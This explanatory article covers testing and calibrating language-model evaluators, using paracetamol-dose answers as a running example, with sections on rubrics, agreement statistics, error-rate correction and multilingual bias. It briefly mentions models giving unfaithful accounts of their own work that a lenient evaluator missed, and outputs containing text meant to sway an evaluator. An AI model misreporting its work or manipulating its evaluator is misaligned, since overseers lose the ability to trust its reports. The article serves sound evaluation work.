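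For a very large number of items, it may be worth running comparisons once and using them to train a model that scores items singly. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for personal judgments, such as how harmful a request seems to a particular person. About 50 to 60 comparisons per item were enough, so 1,000 items would need at most 60,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take nearly 500,000. The trained model scores an item in a single step by taking the mean over the digits 0 to 9. Its average error in predicting people's harm ratings was 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.203 for the same base model when it was only given examples. These ratings are opinions, so the result is little evidence that the method would detect false statements.

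### Criteria drawn from sample answers

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, use comparison to decide what a single score should measure. Their method has three steps for each question:

1. Three different models write sample answers.
2. The evaluator compares the samples, turns the important differences into criteria, and gives the criteria weights that add up to 100.
3. The evaluator scores each new answer on its own, from 1 to 3 on each criterion, and adds up the weighted scores.

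In the full version, the evaluator also sees a baseline answer and the scores it gave that answer, which helps keep its scale consistent. The comparison happens only once per question, so the computation grows with the number of answers rather than the number of pairs.

If the samples gave different daily limits for paracetamol, the limit would be an obvious criterion. But the evaluator can't learn the correct limit from a criterion such as "gives the correct limit".

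Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the method on 636 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. The table shows how often the scores of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, matched that preference.

| What guided the scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General instructions | 56.9% |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 61.3% |
| Criteria from three samples by one model | 59.7% |
| Criteria from samples by three models | 64.7% |
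| The same, with a baseline answer | 69.6% |

The full method also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 59.6 to 74.5 percent and GPT-4.1's from 61.2 to 72.0 percent. Weighted totals can take many more values than a score from 1 to 10, so part of the gain may come from fewer ties. But criteria written from the question alone should have the same advantage, and they did worse than criteria drawn from three models' samples.

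The 69.6 percent is also the best of six results, each from a different ordering of the sample answers. The average was 67.7 percent and the lowest 66.1, so the order in which the samples are compared affects the criteria. On RewardBench 2, which includes factual errors, accuracy rose only from 55.5 to 58.7 percent. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover factuality.

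### Rubrics and yes-or-no checklists

Developers can also write the criteria themselves, as a rubric that describes good and bad answers or as a checklist of yes-or-no questions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists with Claude 5.5 models as evaluators. A single "no" failed the whole output. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote general checks for two public, human-labelled datasets. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries based on supplied texts, and SummEdits contains summaries of conversations. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the evaluator.

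| Instructions | RAGTruth, good passed | RAGTruth, bad caught | RAGTruth, balanced accuracy | SummEdits, good passed | SummEdits, bad caught | SummEdits, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 81% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 76% | 84% |
| 3 checks | 78% | 93% | 85% | 86% | 77% | 82% |
| 6 checks | 56% | 96% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| 10 checks | 41% | 95% | 68% | 77% | 84% | 80% |

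Longer checklists mostly made the evaluator stricter without making it more accurate. One RAGTruth check, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions, because answering from several passages usually means combining them.

Checklists were much more useful for finding omissions. In another test, the evaluators graded reports on security weaknesses in simulated computer systems. Without a checklist, Sonnet passed every correct report and every report that had missed a weakness. With six hand-written checks, it rejected all the incomplete reports and passed about 96 percent of the correct ones. The person who wrote the checks knew which weaknesses the researchers had planted, so a checklist written without that knowledge would probably catch fewer omissions.

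Twelve checks written by Opus also caught every flawed report, but passed only 4 percent of the correct ones. Most of the wrong rejections came from requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing a weakness. The paracetamol question needs only a few checks:

> 1. Does the answer give the adult maximum as 4 grams in 24 hours?
> 2. Does it warn that other medicines may contain paracetamol?
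> 3. Does it tell anyone who has taken too much to get medical help at once, even if they feel well?

A fourth check on whether the answer recommends keeping tablets away from children may seem sensible, but it would fail Answer A.

As with serious claims, false alarms add up when every check must pass. In one test by Asgari and colleagues, allowing a single "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6 to 69.4 percent. But that rule would also pass Answer B, which fails only the dose check, so the rule should allow a "no" only on a minor check.

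A model that revises a checklist without using human labels can make it worse. When Opus revised the hand-written checks, it added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 percent. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model clarify the criteria on which five evaluators disagreed most. On news summaries, this increased the evaluators' agreement with each other but not with human experts. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

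The developer can revise the checks better with a small set of answers that people have passed or failed. Asgari and colleagues divide each rejection equally among the checks that caused it, so if three checks fail an answer, each gets a third of the rejection. The rejection counts as wrong if people passed the answer and correct if they failed it. A check with many wrong rejections and few correct ones probably needs rewriting or removing.

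Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding examples and context generally brought GPT-4o's essay scores closer to human ones. When GPT-4o checked whether answers followed instructions, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.464 if each question had a separate prompt. With all the questions in one prompt, it answered "yes" too readily and the correlation was 0.167. Splitting a judgment into checks isn't always an improvement, though, since GPT-4o's single overall scores had a correlation of 0.536 with people's overall scores.

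Even detailed rubrics leave a lot to the evaluator's judgment. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B agreed with human annotators on 89.3 percent of 664 rubric items. At that rate, the model and the annotators would often disagree about at least one item on a long checklist.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four evaluators a step-by-step rubric and a reference solution for grading 224 high-school students' maths answers. The best evaluator gave the same score as an expert grader on 38 percent of answers and was wrong by at least two points on 26 percent. A second human grader matched the expert on 82 percent of a sample of 50. All four evaluators did better on answers written by language models, so testing a rubric on those may overstate how well it works on human ones.

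### A combined procedure

Claim checks don't identify the best of several accurate answers, and comparison can't show that its winner is acceptable. A developer choosing among several answers to one question could combine them as follows:

1. Check every answer's claims against the source, and remove any answer with a serious claim that the source contradicts. If the source doesn't settle a serious claim, ask a person to review the answer.
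2. Compare the remaining answers for factual reliability and completeness, either in pairs in both orders or all together in several orders.
3. Compare the winner with a fixed reference answer in both orders. Reject the winner if the reference is better.

Suppose there are four answers about paracetamol. A is correct, B gives the daily maximum as 6 grams, C is cautious but gives no figure, and D gives 5 grams. Claim checks remove B and D, and A then beats C in a comparison. Without A, C would have won by default, and only comparing it with the reference would have shown that it wasn't good enough.

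The reference should be the weakest answer the developer would show a user, with correct facts and all essential warnings. A more polished reference would make the evaluator reject acceptable answers. Each question needs its own reference, so this step suits test questions and common queries. For other questions, a short checklist can set the minimum standard.

False alarms do less harm when there are several good candidates. If claim checks wrongly remove 19 percent of good answers, and these mistakes are independent, then among prompts with four good answers, the checks would remove all four only about once in 800 prompts. But the mistakes may not be independent, because an outdated leaflet could lead the evaluator to reject the same correct dose in every answer.

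A weaker evaluator could also use the claim verdicts as the separate analysis that PRePAIR requires before a comparison. The evidence for the different parts of this procedure comes from different experiments, so the accuracy of the full procedure is unknown.

### What the methods cost

The table gives the number of evaluator calls for 1,000 prompts with four answers each, assuming one call per claim verdict. The prices are rough estimates based on the study by Han and Kim, who paid $236.69 for 129,770 calls at bulk rates, or about 0.18 cents per call.

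| Method | Calculation | Calls | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 1,000 × 4 answers | 4,000 | $7 |
| Every pair, both orders | 1,000 × 6 pairs × 2 | 12,000 | $22 |
| Listwise, seven orders | 1,000 × 7 | 7,000 | $13 |
| Claim verdicts | 1,000 × 4 answers × 8 claims | 32,000 | $58 |

Comparison prompts are also longer. In Landesberg's test with GPT-4.1-mini, scoring four answers to each of 100 prompts used about 199,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), and comparing all six pairs once used about 479,000. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take about 2 million tokens to score the answers separately and 9.6 million to compare every pair in both orders. Claim checking takes extra work too, because the evaluator must first extract the claims and may have to search for evidence.

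If claim checks leave two answers for each prompt, the combined procedure takes 36,000 calls, made up of 32,000 claim verdicts, 2,000 comparisons of the remaining pair and 2,000 comparisons of the winner with the reference. Ranking the answers first takes 17,000 calls, because each prompt needs seven listwise calls, eight claim verdicts on the winner and two comparisons with the reference. If 200 winners fail the claim check and the runners-up pass, the total rises by about 1,600.

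Ranking answers before checking their claims takes less computation, but it leaves false answers in the list, where they can affect how the evaluator ranks the others. Tripathi and colleagues found that changing one answer in a list of three can reverse the order of the other two. Checking claims first is therefore better when a mistake could injure someone.

### Matching the method to the job

A live system usually has only one answer to each question, so the evaluator has nothing to compare it with. A developer ranking models, however, has many answers from each model. Comparing every pair of 22 models on 750 questions takes 173,250 comparisons.

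Comparing each model only with a fixed one, called an anchor, takes about a tenth as many comparisons as comparing every pair. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found that middling models make the best anchors. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions did little to help rank the others. With o3 as the anchor, the ranking correlated at 0.82 with the one based on every pair, compared with 0.96 when Gemma 3 27B was the anchor.

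Even with a good anchor, it takes many questions to tell similar models apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that if one model does better than another on 55 percent of the questions that distinguish them, detecting the difference takes about 1,000 questions with the most informative anchor and nearly 1,400 with o3 as the anchor.

| Job | Main method | Useful addition | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
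| Monitoring a live system | Single-item scoring with the source and a short checklist | Claim checks on low-scoring answers and a random sample | A plausible false detail gets a high score |
| Choosing one answer | Claim checks, then comparison, then a reference answer | Human review of serious claims that the source doesn't settle | The evaluator accepts a false claim and then prefers the answer for its style |
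| Ranking models | Comparison with a middling anchor, in both orders | Direct comparisons between closely ranked models | The top model still makes dangerous mistakes |
| Auditing for rare falsehoods | Claim checks against reliable sources | Human review of every flag and a sample of unflagged answers | False alarms outnumber real errors |

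## Testing an evaluator before relying on it

After choosing a method, a developer still has to test how well it works on the answers it will judge in practice, but many do little testing. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 13 used no human experts to validate the evaluator, and the median number of experts was three.

### Building the test set

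A good test combines ordinary answers with deliberately damaged ones:

1. Draw a random sample of answers from the real setting. Have at least two people label each answer separately, before anyone sees the evaluator's verdicts.
2. Use part of the sample to improve the prompt, and keep the rest for the final test.
3. Plant errors of graded severity in correct answers, and make harmless edits to other copies of them.
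4. If the evaluator will compare answers, add pairs that are close in quality, because easy pairs flatter it.
5. Run the evaluator with the model, prompt and evidence it will have in practice.
6. Calculate recall for each kind of error, and specificity for unedited correct answers and for harmless edits.

*Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a Google guide from Chrome for Developers, also separates tuning from testing. The developer refines the prompt until the evaluator's verdicts consistently match human ones, then tests the evaluator on new inputs. Without new inputs, the test would measure only how well the prompt fits the examples used to refine it.

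The labels should allow for uncertainty. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that developers usually combine several people's ratings into one label and treat it as correct, even when the criteria allow more than one reasonable reading. If two pharmacists disagree about whether an answer is misleading, an evaluator that agrees with either of them hasn't clearly made a mistake. It is better to report such answers separately.

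For the paracetamol question, the damaged versions of Answer A might look like this:

| Change to Answer A | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| "4 grams" becomes "4,000 milligrams" | No error |
| The gap between doses becomes five hours instead of four | Minor error, on the safe side |
| The warning about cold remedies disappears | Serious omission |
| The daily maximum becomes 6 grams | Serious error, easy to miss |
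| The daily maximum becomes 60 grams | Serious error, easy to notice |

The test includes the harmless edit because an evaluator that reacts to every change will also catch many errors, as Doddapaneni and colleagues showed.

### Counting the evaluator's mistakes

A single figure for recall can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a developer plants 50 obvious errors, 30 wrong doses and 20 omissions, and the evaluator catches all the obvious errors, 27 of the wrong doses and 8 of the omissions. Its overall recall is 85 percent, but it misses 60 percent of the omissions.

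An evaluator can also flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models on text that cited clauses no longer in force. A model got credit only if it named the outdated clause and gave that reason. The score was

Discrimination = share of faults caught for the right reason − share of matched correct answers flagged

An evaluator that catches 90 percent of faults but also flags 80 percent of the matched correct answers scores only 10 points.

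The fifth step, testing with the real prompt, is easy to get wrong. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) describes a chatbot that told a parent to try giving melatonin to a 10-year-old for a few weeks and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long list that included the same rule. Every model tested became less consistent as the list grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. A developer who tests each rule separately but deploys them all in one prompt will therefore overestimate recall.

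If an evaluator combines many small decisions into a final verdict, people need to check the verdict as well as the decisions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this because the verdict could be wrong even when most of the small decisions were right. Claim checking carries the same risk, because mistakes about single claims add up.

### Why high agreement can hide missed errors

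Developers often report an evaluator's rate of agreement with people. Like plain accuracy, this figure can be high even when the evaluator misses every error. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an evaluator checked whether models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had described their own work faithfully. It labelled all 105 responses faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 of them but missed all three inaccurate ones.

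Kappa exposes this problem by correcting for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An evaluator that always answers "faithful" would be expected to agree on 102 of 105 responses by chance alone, so its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero. Norman and colleagues argue that reporting agreement without correcting for chance, as is usual, systematically overstates how well evaluators can tell good answers from bad.

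*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Language models looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence should be grammatical. Their verdicts agreed with the human majority 94 to 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than a five-person panel's did. But only 5.5 percent of the pairs were faulty, so a model that flagged nothing would have agreed about as often. The models found 9 to 20 percent of the faulty pairs, while one person working alone found 47 percent.

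A developer should choose the measure and the pass mark before looking at the results. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of reports on disasters, required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name the statistic. All four evaluators passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa. The kind of text also mattered. One evaluator, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.762 on reports written by professionals but 0.470 on reports written by models, the kind an evaluator usually has to judge.

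How often people agree with each other is a useful standard for judging how often an evaluator agrees with them. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), an evaluator of meeting summaries agreed with two annotators about as often as they agreed with each other when judging completeness, but less often when judging faithfulness. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends this idea to data in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the evaluator's, and tests whether agreement among the three labels falls. When almost every answer is correct, though, replacing a careful person with an evaluator that never flags anything may barely change the agreement, so it is still necessary to measure recall.

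### When falsehoods are rare

Rare falsehoods lower an evaluator's precision, and they also distort estimates of how often a chatbot makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 answers include 200 with a falsehood, or 2 percent. An evaluator with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a falsehood | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| No falsehood | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
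| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

Precision is 170/660, or 26 percent, so about three in four flags are false alarms. The evaluator is still useful for finding falsehoods, because a reviewer who reads the 660 flagged answers will find 170, while 660 answers chosen at random would contain about 13.

The flag rate of 6.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot makes mistakes, since it is more than three times the true rate. A developer who knows the evaluator's recall and specificity can correct it. If θ is the true share of answers with a falsehood and p is the share flagged, then

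p = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 2%

The numerator is the flag rate minus the 5 percent false-alarm rate. The denominator is the share of false answers that the evaluator flags minus the share of true answers that it flags. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language-model evaluators.

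### How uncertainty carries over

The correction is only as accurate as the recall and specificity used in it. The table shows how slight changes in those figures affect the formula's result when the flag rate stays at 6.6 percent.

| Recall | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.93 | −0.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.3% |
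| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.8% |

Changing the specificity by one percentage point moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, more than half the rate the developer wants to measure. Changing the recall by ten points barely affects the estimate, because so few answers contain a falsehood. The first row gives a negative rate, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate.

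The formula becomes much less stable when the evaluator is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the range of plausible estimates can widen sharply when recall plus specificity is only a little above 1. With a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula's denominator is 0.15, and a one-percentage-point error in specificity moves the estimate by six or seven percentage points.

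*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an evaluator monitoring AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The evaluator flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that the true failure rate can't be inferred from a flag rate of zero, and that only human labels can establish it.

One way to carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate is to simulate it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. On labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated these steps 10,000 times:

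1. Draw a new random set of papers from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculate the model's rate of "similar" verdicts.
2. Draw new values for recall and specificity, as if the test on 70 and 94 pairs had happened again.
3. Put all three numbers into the formula.

The range to report is the middle 95 percent of the results. This assumes that recall and specificity are the same on the full data as on the labelled pairs, which might not be true if the full data contain harder cases.

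A standard statistical range can be too narrow when the fault is rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated surveys for a condition that affected 1 percent of people, using a test with 99 percent recall and specificity, an accuracy few language-model evaluators match. In one set of simulations, which also adjusted for who took part, only 59 percent of the 95 percent ranges contained the true rate.

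### How many human labels to collect

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and measure, and its software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. Developers should choose the items to label at random and tune the evaluator on other items.

Thirty labeled answers may be enough to estimate an average quality score, but they are too few to test whether an evaluator catches rare falsehoods. If 2 percent of answers contain a falsehood, a random sample of 30 has a 55 percent chance of containing none. Even a sample of 1,000 would include only about 20. If the evaluator caught 17 of those, its recall could plausibly be between 62 and 97 percent.

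Measuring specificity takes even more labels. To measure a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,800 error-free answers. Niwa and colleagues' payments imply a price of $60 per answer, which would bring the total to over $100,000. Specialists can cost much more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

A developer who has 1,800 random answers labeled by people might not need the evaluator to estimate the rate of falsehoods. If people find 36 falsehoods, the rate is 2 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the developer instead uses those labels to measure the evaluator's recall and specificity, and then uses these to correct its flag rate on 10,000 other answers, the margin is about 1.4 points.

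A method called PPI++ combines the two kinds of evidence. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* sets it out,

Estimate = human rate on the labelled answers + λ × (flag rate on the other answers − flag rate on the labelled answers)

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the evaluator is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human count. The gain in precision depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using an evaluator with a ρ² below 0.2. In the example with 10,000 answers, the evaluator has a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, but its ρ² is about 0.20, so it barely meets that threshold. Using it would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about a fifth.

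A developer can learn more from the same number of human labels by labeling some kinds of item more than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* proposes having the evaluator rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item where the evaluator's ratings predict human ones poorly. To measure recall, people could also read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. But only 30 of the 9,340 unflagged answers in the example contain a falsehood, so a sample of 1,000 would include about three of them. Planted errors are useful because they provide enough false answers to measure recall for each kind of error, although the mix of errors may differ from the one in real use.

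### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

The best account of false alarms in a working system comes from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or an answer that cuts off. Analysts review the flags and decide whether to change the product. Before the evaluators were overhauled, a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use and did not confirm 94 percent of them.

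The team made three changes:

- Some evaluators now run up to five times on the same answer and raise a main alert only if every run fails it.
- Each evaluator uses whichever of three models suits its task best.
- Revised rubrics reserve a failing verdict for clear and important faults. Some tell the evaluator to pass an answer if the violation is a judgment call, or if the fault doesn't dominate the answer.

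Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 invented prompts with answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6 to 48.9 percent.

The improvement is large enough to be convincing, but the exact figures are less certain. The team relied partly on fixed rules to decide which of the earlier flags were false, whereas people checked all the later ones. They also measured the final result on the same prompts they had used to choose the settings. Because they applied the changes in different combinations, the results don't show how much each one helped, though the team's records suggest the revised rubrics helped most.

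Also, 30 of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or cut-off answers, which are fairly easy to recognise. The factual-accuracy evaluator, which uses a single run of GPT-5.4, went from flagging about 48 of the 2,482 answers to flagging one. Nobody labelled the answers it passed, so it is unknown how many of them contained false claims.

The team wrote 570 examples, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator, to check that the evaluators could still catch severe failures. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the chatbot comments only on the essay. All 21 evaluators caught every example meant for them. But an evaluator that catches all 12 of its examples could still have a true recall as low as 73.5 percent.

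This test can't show whether the evaluators catch subtle errors, because the team removed every borderline case. The changes could easily have made subtle errors harder to catch. If a single run flags a subtle error 70 percent of the time and the runs are independent, three runs will all flag it 34 percent of the time and five runs only 17 percent. If a single run flags an obvious error 99 percent of the time, all five runs would still flag it 95 percent of the time. Similarly, a rule that a fault must dominate the answer would pass Answer B, where seven of the eight claims are true.

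Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say their approach would be wrong for a system that blocks harmful messages as they appear. The approach makes sense for analysts who have little time and want clear reasons to change a product. For medical answers, the developer should plant errors like the 6-gram limit and measure recall on them before and after each change.

The team's experience also shows why testing an evaluator once isn't enough. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of answers that passed fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day, although the answers were no worse. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled answers after every change of model or prompt would reveal such a shift quickly.

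### Testing each language separately

An evaluator that works in English may do worse in other languages. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, asked models to write articles based on false claims in eight languages. Native speakers labelled each response as complying or refusing, and language models then judged the same responses. Agreement with the human labels was typically above 85 percent, but noticeably lower and more variable for Igbo, a language spoken in Nigeria.

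Even high agreement with human labels means little in some of these languages. Humans labeled more than 97 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's responses in Nepali as complying with the request, so an evaluator that always answered "complied" would have matched more than 97 percent of the labels. In a larger experiment, Llama judged its own responses to prompts about 195 countries and rated between 73 and 87 percent of its Nepali responses as complying for every country. The prompts used different names and places, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the drop could be compliance that the evaluator missed.

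Deciding whether a model complied is also much easier than deciding whether a statement is true. Khan and colleagues tested the harder task by having Llama search the web and classify claims as factual or not. Its accuracy was highest for claims about the United States and consistently low in Igbo. For several regions, it did best when it searched in the local language. It also rejected many true claims when it didn't find clear support, so a developer could mistake a lack of local web pages for a high rate of falsehoods.

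Developers often leave such differences unmeasured. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that 15 of 33 papers relied on evaluators from a single model family. It also describes a case in which nobody checked the evaluator's French, German, Italian or Chinese verdicts against human ones. Developers should measure recall and specificity in each language, and should not use English figures to correct error rates in other languages.

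### Google's guidance and errors that models share

In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing evaluators, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises. It has three parts:

1. Run the evaluator several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
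3. Use separate evaluators for separate criteria, and run at least two different models on the same output.

The second part is the most important, because a lenient evaluator can give stable scores and agree with other lenient evaluators. Google suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice, without immediate human review, when its evaluations are getting worse. That works if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

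If the model that wrote Answer B learned from its training data that the daily maximum is 6 grams, an evaluator trained on similar data may have learned the same thing and pass the answer. Adding more evaluators helps less than their number suggests. If n evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, a standard formula gives the number of independent evaluators they are worth:

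Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites research showing that correlated errors can reduce a panel of language models to a small effective number of votes. If the errors of 32 evaluators have a correlation of 0.5, the panel is worth about two independent evaluators.

Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to evaluators whose outputs are highly correlated. But two evaluators can agree because both are right. Comparing their verdicts with human labels can show whether they are right or share a mistake, which the verdicts alone can't show.

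A similar problem arises when models share a tendency to approve what they check. In an experiment described in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most of them almost always accepted the feedback, whether or not it was correct. A statistical correction based on human labels estimated the quality of the feedback better than any method of combining the models' votes, even with the smallest amount of labelled data. Models can also share preferences. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language-model evaluators significantly favoured search results ranked by other language models.

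An output can also contain text meant to sway its evaluator, so the test set should include some examples.

Tests with planted errors can miss mistakes that the chatbot and evaluator share, because the person or model planting an error starts from the right answer, which the evaluator may also have learned. The developer should therefore also collect the chatbot's own errors, found by people checking its answers against reliable sources, and measure recall on those separately. If the evaluator catches 85 percent of planted errors but only 40 percent of the chatbot's own, the lower figure is a better guide to how many false answers will reach users.
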